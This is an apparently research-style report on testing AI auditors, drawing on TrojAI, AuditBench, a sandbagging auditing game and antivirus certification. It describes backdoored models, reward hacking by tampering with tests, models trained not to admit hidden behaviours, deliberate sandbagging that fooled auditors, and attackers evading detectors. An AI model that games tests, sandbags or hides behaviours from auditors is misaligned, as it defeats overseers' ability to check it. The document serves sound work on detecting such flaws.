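The American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a long programme, TrojAI, in which teams competed to detect planted backdoors, or trojans. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), also discusses "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model acquires from ordinary training data. For instance, a model that has seen football pitches beside schools but seldom beside military bases may mistake a base with a pitch for a school. An adversary who noticed this could disguise a base by building a pitch beside it.

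The researchers began with clean models that the detectors had misjudged. In most rounds of the competition, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The researchers didn't establish that these models had natural trojans. Some of the models had undergone unusually strong training against adversarial inputs, which may by itself have caused the errors.

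In a more direct test, Reese and colleagues searched for small patches that would make a traffic-sign recognition model misread a sign. They found some that worked on clean models. In models with a planted backdoor, they sometimes found the planted trigger itself. Excluding those cases, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The researchers concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack.

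For image models, the planted flaw was unrealistically strong. An auditor who has practised on triggers that never fail might dismiss a weakness that works half the time, even though it could be serious in a real system. Grading is also a problem. TrojAI tested for deliberate tampering, so a detector that flagged a clean model was wrong. But an AI auditor is also supposed to find unintended behaviour, so one who reports a real natural weakness in a "clean" test model deserves credit.

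Reese and colleagues also tried to measure natural weaknesses directly. They compared how often a model makes errors on one class of image when a circumstance that shouldn't matter, such as the time of day, changes from $z'$ to $z$:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{error} \mid Z = z,\, Y = y) - P(\text{error} \mid Z = z',\, Y = y)$$

$Y$ is the true class and $Z$ is the circumstance. This was applied to a model that classifies satellite images. For military facilities, the model's error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed sharply from its rate at other times (z-score −14.3). That window was chosen as the most extreme of many, which exaggerates the score, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce one this large. The calculation also assumes that the time is unrelated to other circumstances, such as the region in the picture, and this assumption is doubtful for satellites.

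Examiners could use this approach to test candidates on a natural flaw. They would first find the weakness with labelled data, then give candidates the model without that data and see who finds it. The researchers haven't yet compared these scores with detectors' false alarms, and they have tried the method only on images. Their chapter on natural trojans in language models analyses deliberately poisoned models, so it provides no natural case for comparison.

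The closest thing to a natural flaw in a language model comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating. For example, a model asked to write a working program might instead tamper with the tests that check it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in the company's real training environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations, although nobody had trained them to do so.

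In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this outside Anthropic. They trained four open-weight models on programming problems that they had made vulnerable to three kinds of cheating. They described the tricks to some models in the prompt, with an instruction not to use them. Other models learned about them from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents.

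All four models learned to cheat in most runs with the prompt, but only two learned to cheat from the documents alone. The wider misbehaviour was much less predictable. On a test called Frame Colleague, one model misbehaved 65% of the time after one training run and 39% after another that differed only in its random seed. A larger model in the same family misbehaved 25% and 15% of the time. Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents alone made two models more misaligned before any cheating, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen.

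These flaws are only partly natural, because the researchers chose the vulnerable problems and told the models how to cheat. But a real developer could accidentally produce the wider misbehaviour in the same way, and Golechha and colleagues consider a plausible origin one mark of a good test model. They reason that similar training should produce roughly similar representations inside the model, so an auditor's methods are more likely to carry over to real cases.

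The drawback of letting flaws arise on their own is that examiners don't know in advance what flaw they will get, so they have to train several models, measure how each one misbehaves and write the answer key afterwards. Some of the models cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A candidate who had practised on models that state their biases openly would be badly prepared for these.

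Software testers face an older version of this problem. They make small deliberate changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and check whether their tests detect them. The practice relies on the coupling hypothesis, which holds that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones. Researchers can check this against real faults, because software projects keep records of those that programmers found and fixed. They can run the same tests on planted and real faults, and count the real ones that no planted fault resembles.

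A certifier of AI auditors would want that count more than any naturalness score, but it requires a collection of natural flaws with known answers. Developers could start one by saving the faulty version of a model whenever they discover a flaw. With even twenty such models, examiners could roughly compare an auditor's success on natural and planted flaws of the same class.

### A checklist for admitting a test model

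Until such a collection exists, examiners can at least refuse models that are unrealistic in ways they know how to measure. Before a test model enters the suite, they should check the following:

1. The flaw appears when it should and seldom otherwise. For their gender bias, Wang and colleagues required biased answers on at least 75% of prompts with the trigger and at most 5% of those without it.
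2. The model keeps nearly all of its base model's general knowledge, chat quality and skill in its own field. There is no established pass mark, so examiners should set one before they see the results.
3. A judge who has seen samples of both models' reasoning can do little better than guess which model wrote a new one.
4. An agent that sees only the activation differences, and can't question the model, fails to name the flaw. If it succeeds, examiners should retrain the model or use it only to test for careless sabotage.
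5. Examiners know how often the model states its flaw in its reasoning, and the suite includes models that rarely do.
6. The clean models have had a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning. Otherwise a candidate can pick out the flawed models by looking for any sign of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that training on chat data alone was enough to make a model's reasoning recognisable.
7. Examiners have searched the clean models for natural weaknesses, and the scoring rules give credit to a candidate who demonstrates one that they missed.
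8. The suite contains the same flaw planted by at least one other recipe, as AuditBench does, and with more than one random seed.
9. Someone has written down how a real developer or saboteur could end up with this flaw. If the only plausible answer is that an examiner put it there, the model belongs in practice material.

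## Evidence on whether detection carries over to unfamiliar flaws

Once researchers have realistic test models, they can measure how well detection carries over to unfamiliar flaws. Most such experiments test automated detectors on a single class of flaw, the backdoor, and many vary only the trigger or how the backdoor was planted. Fewer vary the kind of model or the backdoor's behaviour, and hardly any involve human auditors.

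### A detector trained on a broad mix of backdoors

In 2019 most backdoor detectors relied on one particular trace. Neural Cleanse, for example, searched for a small change that would make the model put any image in the same category, because a simple backdoor creates such a shortcut. But an attacker could avoid creating a single shortcut by choosing a trigger that moved every category along by one, so that the model read a handwritten 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5.

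Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this kind of assumption in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. They trained thousands of small models, half of them backdoored, and then trained a second network (a meta-classifier) to tell the two groups apart.

1. They made 2,048 backdoored models with randomly chosen triggers. A trigger changes an input $x$ into
$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big)$$
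where $m$ marks the part of the input that the trigger covers, $t$ is its pattern and $\alpha$ is its transparency. Random values gave a mix that ranged from small opaque squares to faint patterns across a whole image. They also trained 2,048 clean models.
2. They fed the same ten inputs to every model and joined its outputs into one long list of numbers. The meta-classifier learned to predict from this list whether the model had a backdoor.
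3. They adjusted the ten inputs at the same time as the meta-classifier, until the answers separated the two groups as well as possible.

To examine a new model, a user only has to run it on the ten inputs, which takes milliseconds and usually requires just black-box access.

Xu and colleagues reported their results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a detector gives each model a suspicion score $s$, then, leaving ties aside,

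$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(\text{flawed}) > s(\text{clean})\big)$$

for a flawed and a clean model picked at random. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The figure is easily mistaken for the share of flawed models that the detector catches, but that share depends on where the user sets the cutoff. Suppose that the scores of each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the cutoff flags 5% of clean models. A detector with an AUC of 99% then catches about 95% of the flawed models. At 89% it catches little more than half, and at 81% about a third.

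| What was new to the detector | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (triggers like those in training) | 89.23% | 99.99% |
| Shape of the trigger | 89.38% | 99.93% |
| Goal (every category moves along by one) | 98.62% | 100% |
| Method of planting | 92.78% | 99.99% |
| Data behind the examined models | 83.41% | 99.57% |
| Architecture of the examined models | 81.25% | 89.84% |

The new trigger shapes included hearts and apples that covered many more pixels than the small squares used in training, yet the detector did about as well as before. The result for planting methods is more impressive. Xu and colleagues had planted every backdoor used in training by poisoning the training data, but they then tested the detector on two methods that don't poison that data. One of these, in which the backdoor lies dormant until a user fine-tunes the model, appeared only after they first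 proposed their detector, so they could not have designed it for that method. The detector still scored 99.07% on handwritten digits and 92.78% on colour photographs.

The detector did worse when the models it examined were trained on different data. In one test, the researchers trained their own models on substitute photographs, with rockets in place of aeroplanes and camels in place of horses. The AUC fell from 91.95% to 83.41%, which on the bell-curve assumption would reduce the share of backdoored models caught from about 63% to 39%.

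The lower scores on new architectures are harder to interpret. The researchers trained on five architectures and tested on a sixth, but they used only 64 training models per architecture and reported no score for familiar architectures on the same task. Some of the drop may come from the smaller training set.

They also tried a version that required no knowledge of any flaw. It learned only from clean models and flagged anything unlike them. It scored between 94% and nearly 100% on electricity records, but did no better than guessing on film reviews and on faint triggers spread across handwritten digits. Against one of the unfamiliar planting methods, it did no better than guessing on either set of images, while the version trained on many backdoors scored at least 98.87%. Training on a varied set of known flaws therefore worked better on these new flaws than learning only what clean models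 look like.

However, an attacker who knew the detector's parameters could always train a backdoored model to evade it. Xu and colleagues responded by choosing part of the detector at random after the attacker had finished. This version scored between 75.60% and 97.27% against attackers who knew how it worked but not the random part. An auditor that detects unfamiliar flaws well may therefore still miss flaws designed to evade its method.

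All the flaws were also backdoors in small classifiers. The experiments cover new backdoors, new training recipes and, in one case, new architectures. They don't test whether the detector works on hidden objectives.

### From one round or domain to the next

The TrojAI programme tested backdoor detectors on a much larger scale. Reese and colleagues report that its evaluators built 19,264 models, roughly half of them backdoored, for a series of rounds. The rounds began with image classification and later included text, game-playing agents, malware detection and large language models.

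In most rounds, the evaluators released some models for training and withheld two other sets, test and holdout. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the package without an internet connection and returned a score. Teams could not inspect the test models by hand, so the programme measured how well automated tools transfer, not the investigative skill of the people who built them.

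Reese and colleagues distinguish overfitted detectors, which have memorised their training models, from over-specialised ones, which have learned something real about one round's models that helps little with another round's.

Some submissions overfitted to the training models. In one round, a team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the test models. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the test models, and it beat the round. Teams do not seem to have learned the test set by trial and error, although they could submit roughly every twelve hours. In the submissions examined, scores on the test set were not significantly better than on the holdout set.

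To measure over-specialisation, the evaluators took detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and tested them on models from the other rounds. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February. Secret test models from December would not have exposed this. Examiners who draw their secret models from the same mix as the published ones can catch memorisation, but they will still pass an over-specialised candidate.

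Detectors from earlier rounds had weak results on models from later rounds. The better August detectors generalised only a little to the December models, and none of the December detectors that Reese and colleagues describe did well on the February models. Reese and colleagues count it as a success that some teams' detectors became more general over time. The best example is a team with some February submissions that did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. But the earlier rounds' training models were already public by then, so this is better evidence of retained skill than of transfer, and testing earlier detectors on later models is fairer.

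The scoring may exaggerate this weakness. The comparison used cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $p$ is the detector's stated probability of a backdoor and $y$ is 1 if there is one and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a detector gives a backdoored model 0.95 and a clean one 0.8. It has ranked them correctly, but its average loss is about 0.83, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. Such a detector needs recalibrating, a much easier job than inventing a new method. The programme later made AUC its main measure because early detectors were often right but stated poorly calibrated probabilities.

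Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work on image models often fail on language models. The general idea might carry over, but the teams had to do significant work to apply it in each new domain.

Trigger inversion, arguably the programme's most successful approach, shows why. It works backwards from a model's output to find an input that would set off the backdoor. With an image, the detector can change every pixel slightly and follow the changes that bring it closer to a trigger. But text consists of separate tokens, so the detector can't change a word slightly in the same way. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models because the possible inputs are so numerous and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract concept.

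The TrojAI teams' detectors didn't transfer, but the teams often rebuilt them successfully, which is some evidence of general skill. However, the evaluators always supplied labelled examples of the new problem. Early image rounds came with about a thousand training models, and the language-model rounds came with a dozen or fewer, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored model. An auditor who meets a novel flaw has no labelled examples. TrojAI therefore supports the claim that experts can adapt a method once someone shows them the new kind of flawed model, but it did not test whether they would notice such a flaw unprompted.

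### New recipes and new behaviours in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench's 56 models from every combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to admit to them. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a slant towards Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned a behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had displayed it. The weaker training against admission taught the model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised answers that did.

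The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could hold ordinary conversations with the test model and, in most runs, use one of twelve additional tools. At the end it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms.

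The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained, even when they had the same 14 behaviours. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the second group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain conversation, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points. A certifier who tested only on the first group would overestimate success on the second by more than a factor of two.

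Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, because the second group might be harder even for an auditor who had practised on it. The way Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools helps to separate the two explanations. They used 12 models with six of the behaviours, covering both planting methods but only the weaker training against confession. The stronger training was therefore the part of the recipe missing from the tuning models.

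The clearest comparison is therefore among models trained on documents, which differ only in their training against confession. The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% with plain conversation to 46.9% when that training was the familiar version, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points when it was the unfamiliar one. Plain conversation was tested on the same models, so general difficulty doesn't fully explain why the tools stopped helping.

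One black-box tool held up much better, with its success on document-trained models falling only from 86.6% to 82.6%. It had the test model continue many different pieces of raw text, written by a second language model, instead of answering as an assistant. But the tool suits document-trained models, and its advantage largely disappeared on conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession. It seems to have transferred well where the new recipe left the old by-product in place.

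AuditBench provides much weaker evidence about new behaviours. Eight of its 14 behaviours were not used to tune the tools. AuditBench charts the results for every model but does not report how the tools' benefit on these eight compares with their benefit on the other six. Such a comparison would also need to control for difficulty, since the six might be easier to find.

The evidence from individual cases is mixed. In one of the eight untuned behaviours, the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Plain conversation rarely exposed this. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

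In other cases the tool found evidence of the flaw, but the agent failed to understand it. One model wrote programs that merely reproduced the expected test results. An interpretability tool picked up internal features related to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions. Another model became wildly more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but misread it as sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues comment that checking a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right one is hard. A list of known flaws helps an auditor come up with hypotheses, so it will be least useful for a novel flaw, which the auditor may even mistake for a familiar one.

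A list of known flaws can also narrow an auditor's search. Some agents read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool whose standard scenarios largely concern high-stakes sabotage. They questioned the model about a third as often as agents that had only plain conversation, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the conversation-only agents, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Candidates who prepare from a published list of flaw classes could likewise become better at finding some flaws and worse at finding others without noticing.

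### A flaw that the researchers planted by accident

The closest thing to a novel flaw in these experiments was one introduced by mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model review 11,060 records of their agent's investigations for any behaviour other than the planted one. It found that some test models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply as well.

The cause was a bug in the stronger training against confession. On average, 11.2% of the training examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. In a small test of the worst affected model, 66.3% of responses had the fault. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the model, the rate was 0.6%.

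This is encouraging, because a review with a broad instruction to look for anything unexpected found a flaw that nobody had listed. But the flaw was easy to see and appeared in about a fifth of the records. The same review also flagged other oddities that the researchers could not reliably reproduce in about 17,000 further attempts. An auditor who searches this broadly will need time to rule out such false leads.

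### People looking for unfamiliar targets

There is much less evidence about human auditors. The Marks game tested each team on a single hidden objective, so it can't show how the same people would do on anything else. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game is slightly more informative, because one team worked on an easy version of the problem and then a hard one.

A red team of three or four people built five models for each version, and an auditing team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers and the tests on which each one underperformed. To win outright, the auditors had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every clean model, and give understandable evidence for each accusation.

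In the trial version, the red team made only a token effort to hide the sandbagging. The auditors had 40 person-hours to read transcripts and try different prompts. These methods mostly worked, though the auditors missed one of the two sandbaggers.

The red team then made five new models that were much better at concealing their abilities. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one correctly. Another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models brought their total to two. Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first result is bad but could be partly bad luck.

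Reading transcripts and varying the prompts failed in the final version, where the red team had given models harmless oddities, such as switching languages, that made clean models look suspicious. Probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations, did better and correctly pointed to one model that was deliberately underperforming. But the oddities also triggered the probes, and the auditors found the results hard to trust.

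Training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved clean models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. Training on answers from tests where the model was not sandbagging did not work. The method therefore offers little help with a concealed ability that nobody has thought to test.

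Taylor and colleagues say the auditors failed in the first phase because they relied too heavily on transcripts and prompting, which had mostly worked in the trial. Practice on easy cases may have given the auditors too much confidence in these methods. It's also possible that practice helped and the final models were just much harder. One team and ten models are too few to separate these explanations, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates. Either way, success on crude examples was a poor guide to success on well-concealed ones within the same known class.

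Research on airport security tests more directly how well people detect unfamiliar targets. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley and colleagues (2004) had observers search simulated X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions. Practice made them faster and more accurate. Eye-tracking showed that they became more accurate because they got better at recognising the knives, while their scanning of the bags did not improve. Their performance dropped when unfamiliar targets appeared, so at least part of the skill was specific to the objects they had practised on.

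Auditors can fail in the same way, by seeing a trace of a flaw without recognising it, as the agent in AuditBench did with the over-enthusiastic model. But an audit leaves much more room for reasoning. Someone searching an X-ray image has to judge what is in front of them, whereas an auditor may have weeks to form a theory, run an experiment and change methods. The observers also knew they were looking for weapons, so an unfamiliar target was closer to a new instance of a known class than to a new class. The study gives good reason to doubt that practice automatically produces general skill, but it can't show how much an auditor's ability to reason about odd behaviour would carry over to unfamiliar flaws.

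### General skill or narrow skill

Supporters of the general-skill view can fairly object that most of the failures come from fixed detectors or from one small AI model. People notice when a tool has stopped working and try another. Stronger agents may do the same, so figures from Claude Haiku 4.5 could soon understate what automated auditors can do. Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that varied preparation can produce fairly general detection, at least among backdoors.

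The clearest examples of people adapting come from TrojAI, where someone had already told them what kind of flaw to look for, and this weakens the argument. The sandbagging team also knew what it was looking for and had the chance to change methods, but it still did badly. The evidence suggests that tools have narrow skill. There is too little evidence about people to settle the question, but what exists gives a certifier no grounds for assuming that auditors will find novel flaws nearly as often as known ones.

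Suppose, as before, that 70% of real flaws fall in known classes and that an auditor finds 90% of those. A more cautious assumption about novel flaws is that the auditor's success rate falls by the same proportion as it did between AuditBench's easiest and hardest recipes. The auditor would then find about 39% of novel flaws and about 75% of all flaws. This is only an illustration, because the drop in AuditBench mixes difficulty with unfamiliarity and both groups had the same behaviours. A new class of flaw could easily cause a larger drop.

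A better estimate would require testing the same auditors on classes of flaw they have prepared for and classes they could not have prepared for, which none of these researchers did. The experiment would also have to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. One way is to have half the auditors prepare for backdoors and the other half for hidden objectives, then test everyone on both. If the first group finds 80% of the backdoors and 40% of the hidden objectives, while the second finds 50% and 60%, then preparation raises detection by 30 percentage points for backdoors and 20 for hidden objectives. Because both groups audit the same models, a difficult class lowers both scores and doesn't by itself create a gap between them.

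Even this would probably underestimate the effect of real novelty, because any competent auditor has at least read about backdoors and hidden objectives. To approximate it more closely, examiners would need a held-out class of flaw that the auditors have never heard of.

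## Designing an examination with kinds of flaw the auditor has not prepared for

To test auditors on flaws they haven't prepared for, examiners divide the classes of flaw they know about into a published group and a secret group, then test every auditor on both. This requires six decisions, roughly in the order below.

### Grouping flaws by trace and recipe

Names are a poor basis for dividing flaws into classes. If examiners publish backdoors and hold out password-locked models, auditors can find both by searching for triggers, so the held-out score will measure preparation for backdoors. One name can also cover very different problems. For example, AuditBench's agent did far worse on the same behaviours when the training recipe changed.

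Examiners should therefore record the trace and the recipe of every planted flaw, and put two flaws in the same class if the same method would find both. Experts can judge this without running any audits, but they may overlook similarities. Examiners can instead run standard tools on all the models and record which tools succeed on which models. This can reveal that two flaws with different names share a trace, but only if a current tool can detect that trace. A sensible compromise is to group the flaws by judgement first, then tune a tool on the published classes and test it on the secret ones.

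If the tool works equally well on a secret class, examiners don't have to discard the class. They could label it "near" and report it separately from the more distant ones. Some novel flaws will also leave familiar traces, so examiners who keep only the classes on which every tool fails will make auditors look worse than they are.

### Reserving whole classes

Examiners should withhold a class of flaw completely, including every recipe and example, because one published example can help an auditor recognise the rest. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *TESSERACT* that a malware detector trained on even one variant of a family may recognise many other variants in the test.

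Examiners also have to choose how much to keep secret. If they announce the names of the held-out classes and hide only the models, candidates can object to an unfair choice but can also study those classes beforehand. Keeping the names secret gives a better test, and an outside reviewer bound to confidentiality can check that it is fair. But auditors can't practise on a flaw they have never heard of, so secrecy also leaves them less prepared for real audits. Examiners should therefore publish any class that has already turned up in a commercial model.

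Several small classes are better than one large one. Suppose an auditor's success rate averages $p$ over all classes but varies from class to class with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $m$ held-out classes and $n$ test models in each, the standard error of the held-out score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)-\sigma^2}{mn}}$$

With the invented values $p$ = 0.5 and $\sigma$ = 0.25, thirty models in three classes give a standard error of 0.16. Doubling the number of models in those classes reduces it only to 0.15, while spreading the original thirty over six classes reduces it to 0.13. The formula treats the classes as a random sample of those an auditor might meet, which no examiner can arrange, so the real uncertainty is larger.

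### Writing the brief and adding clean models

The brief is what examiners tell candidates about the task. "Find the trigger in this model" tests whether a candidate can detect a backdoor after someone else has suspected one. An open brief also tests whether the candidate can work out what to suspect, which was often where AuditBench's agent failed. But if the brief says only "report anything odd", candidates cannot know what the examiners consider odd. A better brief states what the model is for and how its developer says it should behave, then asks candidates to report any behaviour that departs from this.

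Examiners can learn more by running the test in two stages. Candidates first work under the open brief and hand in their findings. The examiners then name the class of flaw and let them continue. A candidate who succeeds only in the second stage can detect the flaw but didn't think to look for it. However, the second stage reveals the class to everyone who reaches it.

Some of the models in the examination should be clean, and candidates shouldn't know how many. The share of clean models affects how trustworthy an auditor's accusations look. Suppose an auditor flags 80% of flawed models and 10% of clean ones. If half the models are flawed, 89% of its accusations are correct, but if only one in ten is flawed, 47% are correct.

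Kan and colleagues argue that a test set should have a realistic mix of malicious and harmless apps, and about 10% of their own collection of 259,230 Android apps was malware. Examiners of AI auditors can hardly supply nine clean models for every flawed one, and nobody knows the real proportion of flawed models. They can use fewer clean models if they report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that a government can combine them with its own estimate of that proportion. They still need a fair number of clean models, because an auditor who raises no false alarms on 20 of them could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence.

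### Deciding in advance what counts as a find

Auditors often find only part of a flaw, such as the chocolate in the Marks game but not the objective behind it. Examiners need a rule for scoring partial findings before they see any answers, because the rule can affect the result more than the auditor's skill does.

AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests antivirus software, for example, gives half credit when a product leaves the decision to block a suspicious program to the user. In its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), a product by Emsisoft blocked 777 of 1,463 malicious programs, left 667 to the user and missed 19. With half credit for the 667, it scored 76%. It would have scored 53% with no credit for them and 99% with full credit.

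Examiners could give half credit to an auditor who demonstrates a symptom they can reproduce, and full credit to one who also explains its cause. Graders can quickly compare the explanation with an answer key, but they may be tempted to look for the expected words, and a candidate who has never heard of a kind of flaw won't know its name. Alternatively, they can ask candidates to predict how the model will respond to twenty new prompts. This takes more work, but it rewards candidates who understand the flaw, whatever words they use to describe it. Whichever method they choose, examiners should also publish the score without partial credit.

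Fixed rules also help with appeals. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test August 2011* (2011) describes a few vendors who seemed to be gaming the tests, for instance by claiming that every malicious file their product missed was unimportant. Auditors with a certificate at stake might do the same. Examiners should hear appeals about evidence, such as a claim that a flaw doesn't appear when it should, but not about whether the flaw deserved to be in the test.

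### Reporting two scores

Examiners should publish the auditor's score on known classes of flaw separately from its score on held-out classes, with the number of classes and models behind each. A single average would hide how well the auditor finds kinds of flaw it has not prepared for.

Certifiers have to decide whether the score on held-out classes of flaw affects the certificate. If it does, auditors have a reason to develop skills beyond the published list, but with only a few held-out classes, some good auditors will fail through bad luck. If it doesn't, auditors can ignore it. A certifier could publish the score without a pass mark for the first few rounds, then set a minimum once it knows how much scores vary. Antivirus testers published such a score for years, and at least one well-known certificate never came to depend on it.

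### How antivirus testers certified products on known malware

In the 1990s a researcher named Joe Wells began to collect reports of computer viruses that were infecting real users, and he compiled them into the WildList. By 1997, according to Virus Bulletin's *The WildList* (1997), two testing organisations were using the list as a basis for their tests. One was Virus Bulletin, a British publication that also tests antivirus software.

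A good argument for the WildList was that tests should concentrate on viruses that are causing infections rather than those that exist only in researchers' collections. Bontchev's *The WildList—Still Useful?* (1999) supports this view. Virus Bulletin's VB100 certificate required a product to detect everything on the list without flagging any clean file.

Vendors knew in advance which malware the VB100 test would use. For one round, described in Virus Bulletin's *VB100 comparative review on Windows 7 Pro 64-bit* (2015), the testers used a malware list released a week before the product submission deadline, which they said gave participants "ample time" to prepare. A pass therefore showed that a vendor could add detection for known malware on schedule.

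*The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007), written by two testers, is the best-documented criticism. The list admitted only malware that copies itself, such as viruses and worms. By then, according to figures the paper cites from the vendor Panda, 83% of newly discovered malware were Trojan horses, which generally don't copy themselves, and 8% were worms. The list was also old, because it usually came out about 40 days after the month it covered, and many testers used a version three months older still. Of 84 people listed as reporters in May 2007, only 11 had reported anything.

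Marx and Dessmann also compared the roughly 13 samples added to the list in an average month with the 225,000 new malicious files their laboratory was receiving. This comparison exaggerates the list's shortfall because, as they acknowledge, one family of malware can produce thousands of slightly different files. They would have expected only 100 to 1,000 new entries a month.

Virus Bulletin (2007) reported that Myles Jordan of Microsoft told an industry workshop in 2007 that the industry had kept the WildList for so long because tests based on it were easy to pass. According to the security company Cyren, the list's organisers released an extended version in 2011 that no longer required malware to copy itself. The published list then covered more kinds of malware, but vendors still saw the samples before the test.

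### Freezing a product and waiting for new malware

A retrospective test removes that advantage. Testers stop a product from updating on a certain date, collect malware that appears afterwards and see how much of it the frozen product detects. The vendor can't have prepared for the particular samples, because even the testers didn't have them when the product was frozen.

In August 2011 AV-Comparatives ran both kinds of test. The first used 206,043 samples from the preceding weeks and months. For the second, reported in its *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2011* (2011), it froze the products as they stood on 12 August and tested them on 9,003 samples that appeared between 13 and 20 August.

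| Product | Detected, earlier malware | Detected, later malware |
|---|---|---|
| G DATA | 99.7% | 64.0% |
| Trustport | 99.6% | 61.3% |
| Avira | 99.5% | 62.4% |
| Qihoo | 99.5% | 67.6% |
| Panda | 99.3% | 41.4% |
| eScan | 98.5% | 56.9% |
| F-Secure | 98.5% | 57.5% |
| Bitdefender | 98.4% | 57.2% |
| Kaspersky | 98.3% | 60.1% |
| Avast | 97.3% | 46.1% |
| ESET | 97.3% | 61.6% |
| Microsoft | 92.3% | 48.7% |

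Avast and ESET tied in a test on earlier malware, but ESET detected 15.5 percentage points more of the later samples. Nobody could have learned of this difference from the first test, in which all twelve products scored within eight points of each other.

The drop isn't entirely due to novelty, because the products could consult their vendors' online services in the first test but not in the second. Losing access presumably hurt products that relied heavily on those services, possibly including Panda's. AV-Comparatives later called the complaint about missing online access a "marketing excuse", because such services mostly list malware already identified. Their point is reasonable, but novelty and online access changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

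Eight other vendors, including Symantec and McAfee, declined to take part in the second test. AV-Comparatives suspected that many of them would have scored poorly. A certifier who makes the held-out part of an examination voluntary should expect auditors who would do badly on it to decline.

Virus Bulletin added a frozen test to its reviews in 2009. Hawes (2009), in *VB RAP testing*, explained that it would use malware from the three weeks before the submission deadline and the week after, and he predicted that detection would drop sharply in that last week. By 2017 the testers were using samples from the ten days on either side of the freeze. In Virus Bulletin's (2017) June results, Bitdefender's product detected about 92% of samples from the last five days before the freeze, 74% from the first five days after it and 51% from the next five.

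The certificate didn't depend on these results. In the same round, TGSoft's VirIT detected all of the WildList and passed, although it detected only 28% of the later malware. Emsisoft's product detected 63% of the later malware but failed because it missed a tiny fraction of the WildList. VirIT had also detected only 41% of malware from the ten days before the freeze, so its main weakness was probably in detecting malware outside the list, whether new or not.

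Antivirus products can be poor at detecting recent malware even when fully updated. Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, in *CloudAV*, collected 7,220 malware samples over a year and updated the products the day after they finished. Kaspersky detected 89.2% of samples from the last three months but 78.5% of those from the last week. Avast detected 62.7% and 39.6%. Vendors took an average of 48 days to detect a new threat. An auditor may likewise need time to prepare for a kind of flaw after someone has described it, so publication alone doesn't make that kind of flaw familiar.

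Virus Bulletin eventually retired its frozen test. In an overview of version 1.1 of its *VB100 methodology*, the testers said that the test had become less relevant and its results were hard to interpret. They replaced it with a test on a wider range of malware, which didn't count towards the certificate either. In its plan for the 2026 tests, Virus Bulletin (2025) gives the VB100 the modest aim of establishing whether one layer of a product can detect common, file-based Windows threats without too many false alarms.

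### A frozen test for auditors

A certifier could do the same with auditors:

1. On a fixed date, the auditor deposits everything it would use in an audit, including tools, checklists, written procedures and any AI agents.
2. The certifier waits until someone describes a class of flaw that was unknown on that date.
3. Examiners plant the new flaw in several models, or obtain real ones that have it, and add clean models.
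4. They run the deposited methods on these models and on models with known flaws, with the same access and time for both.

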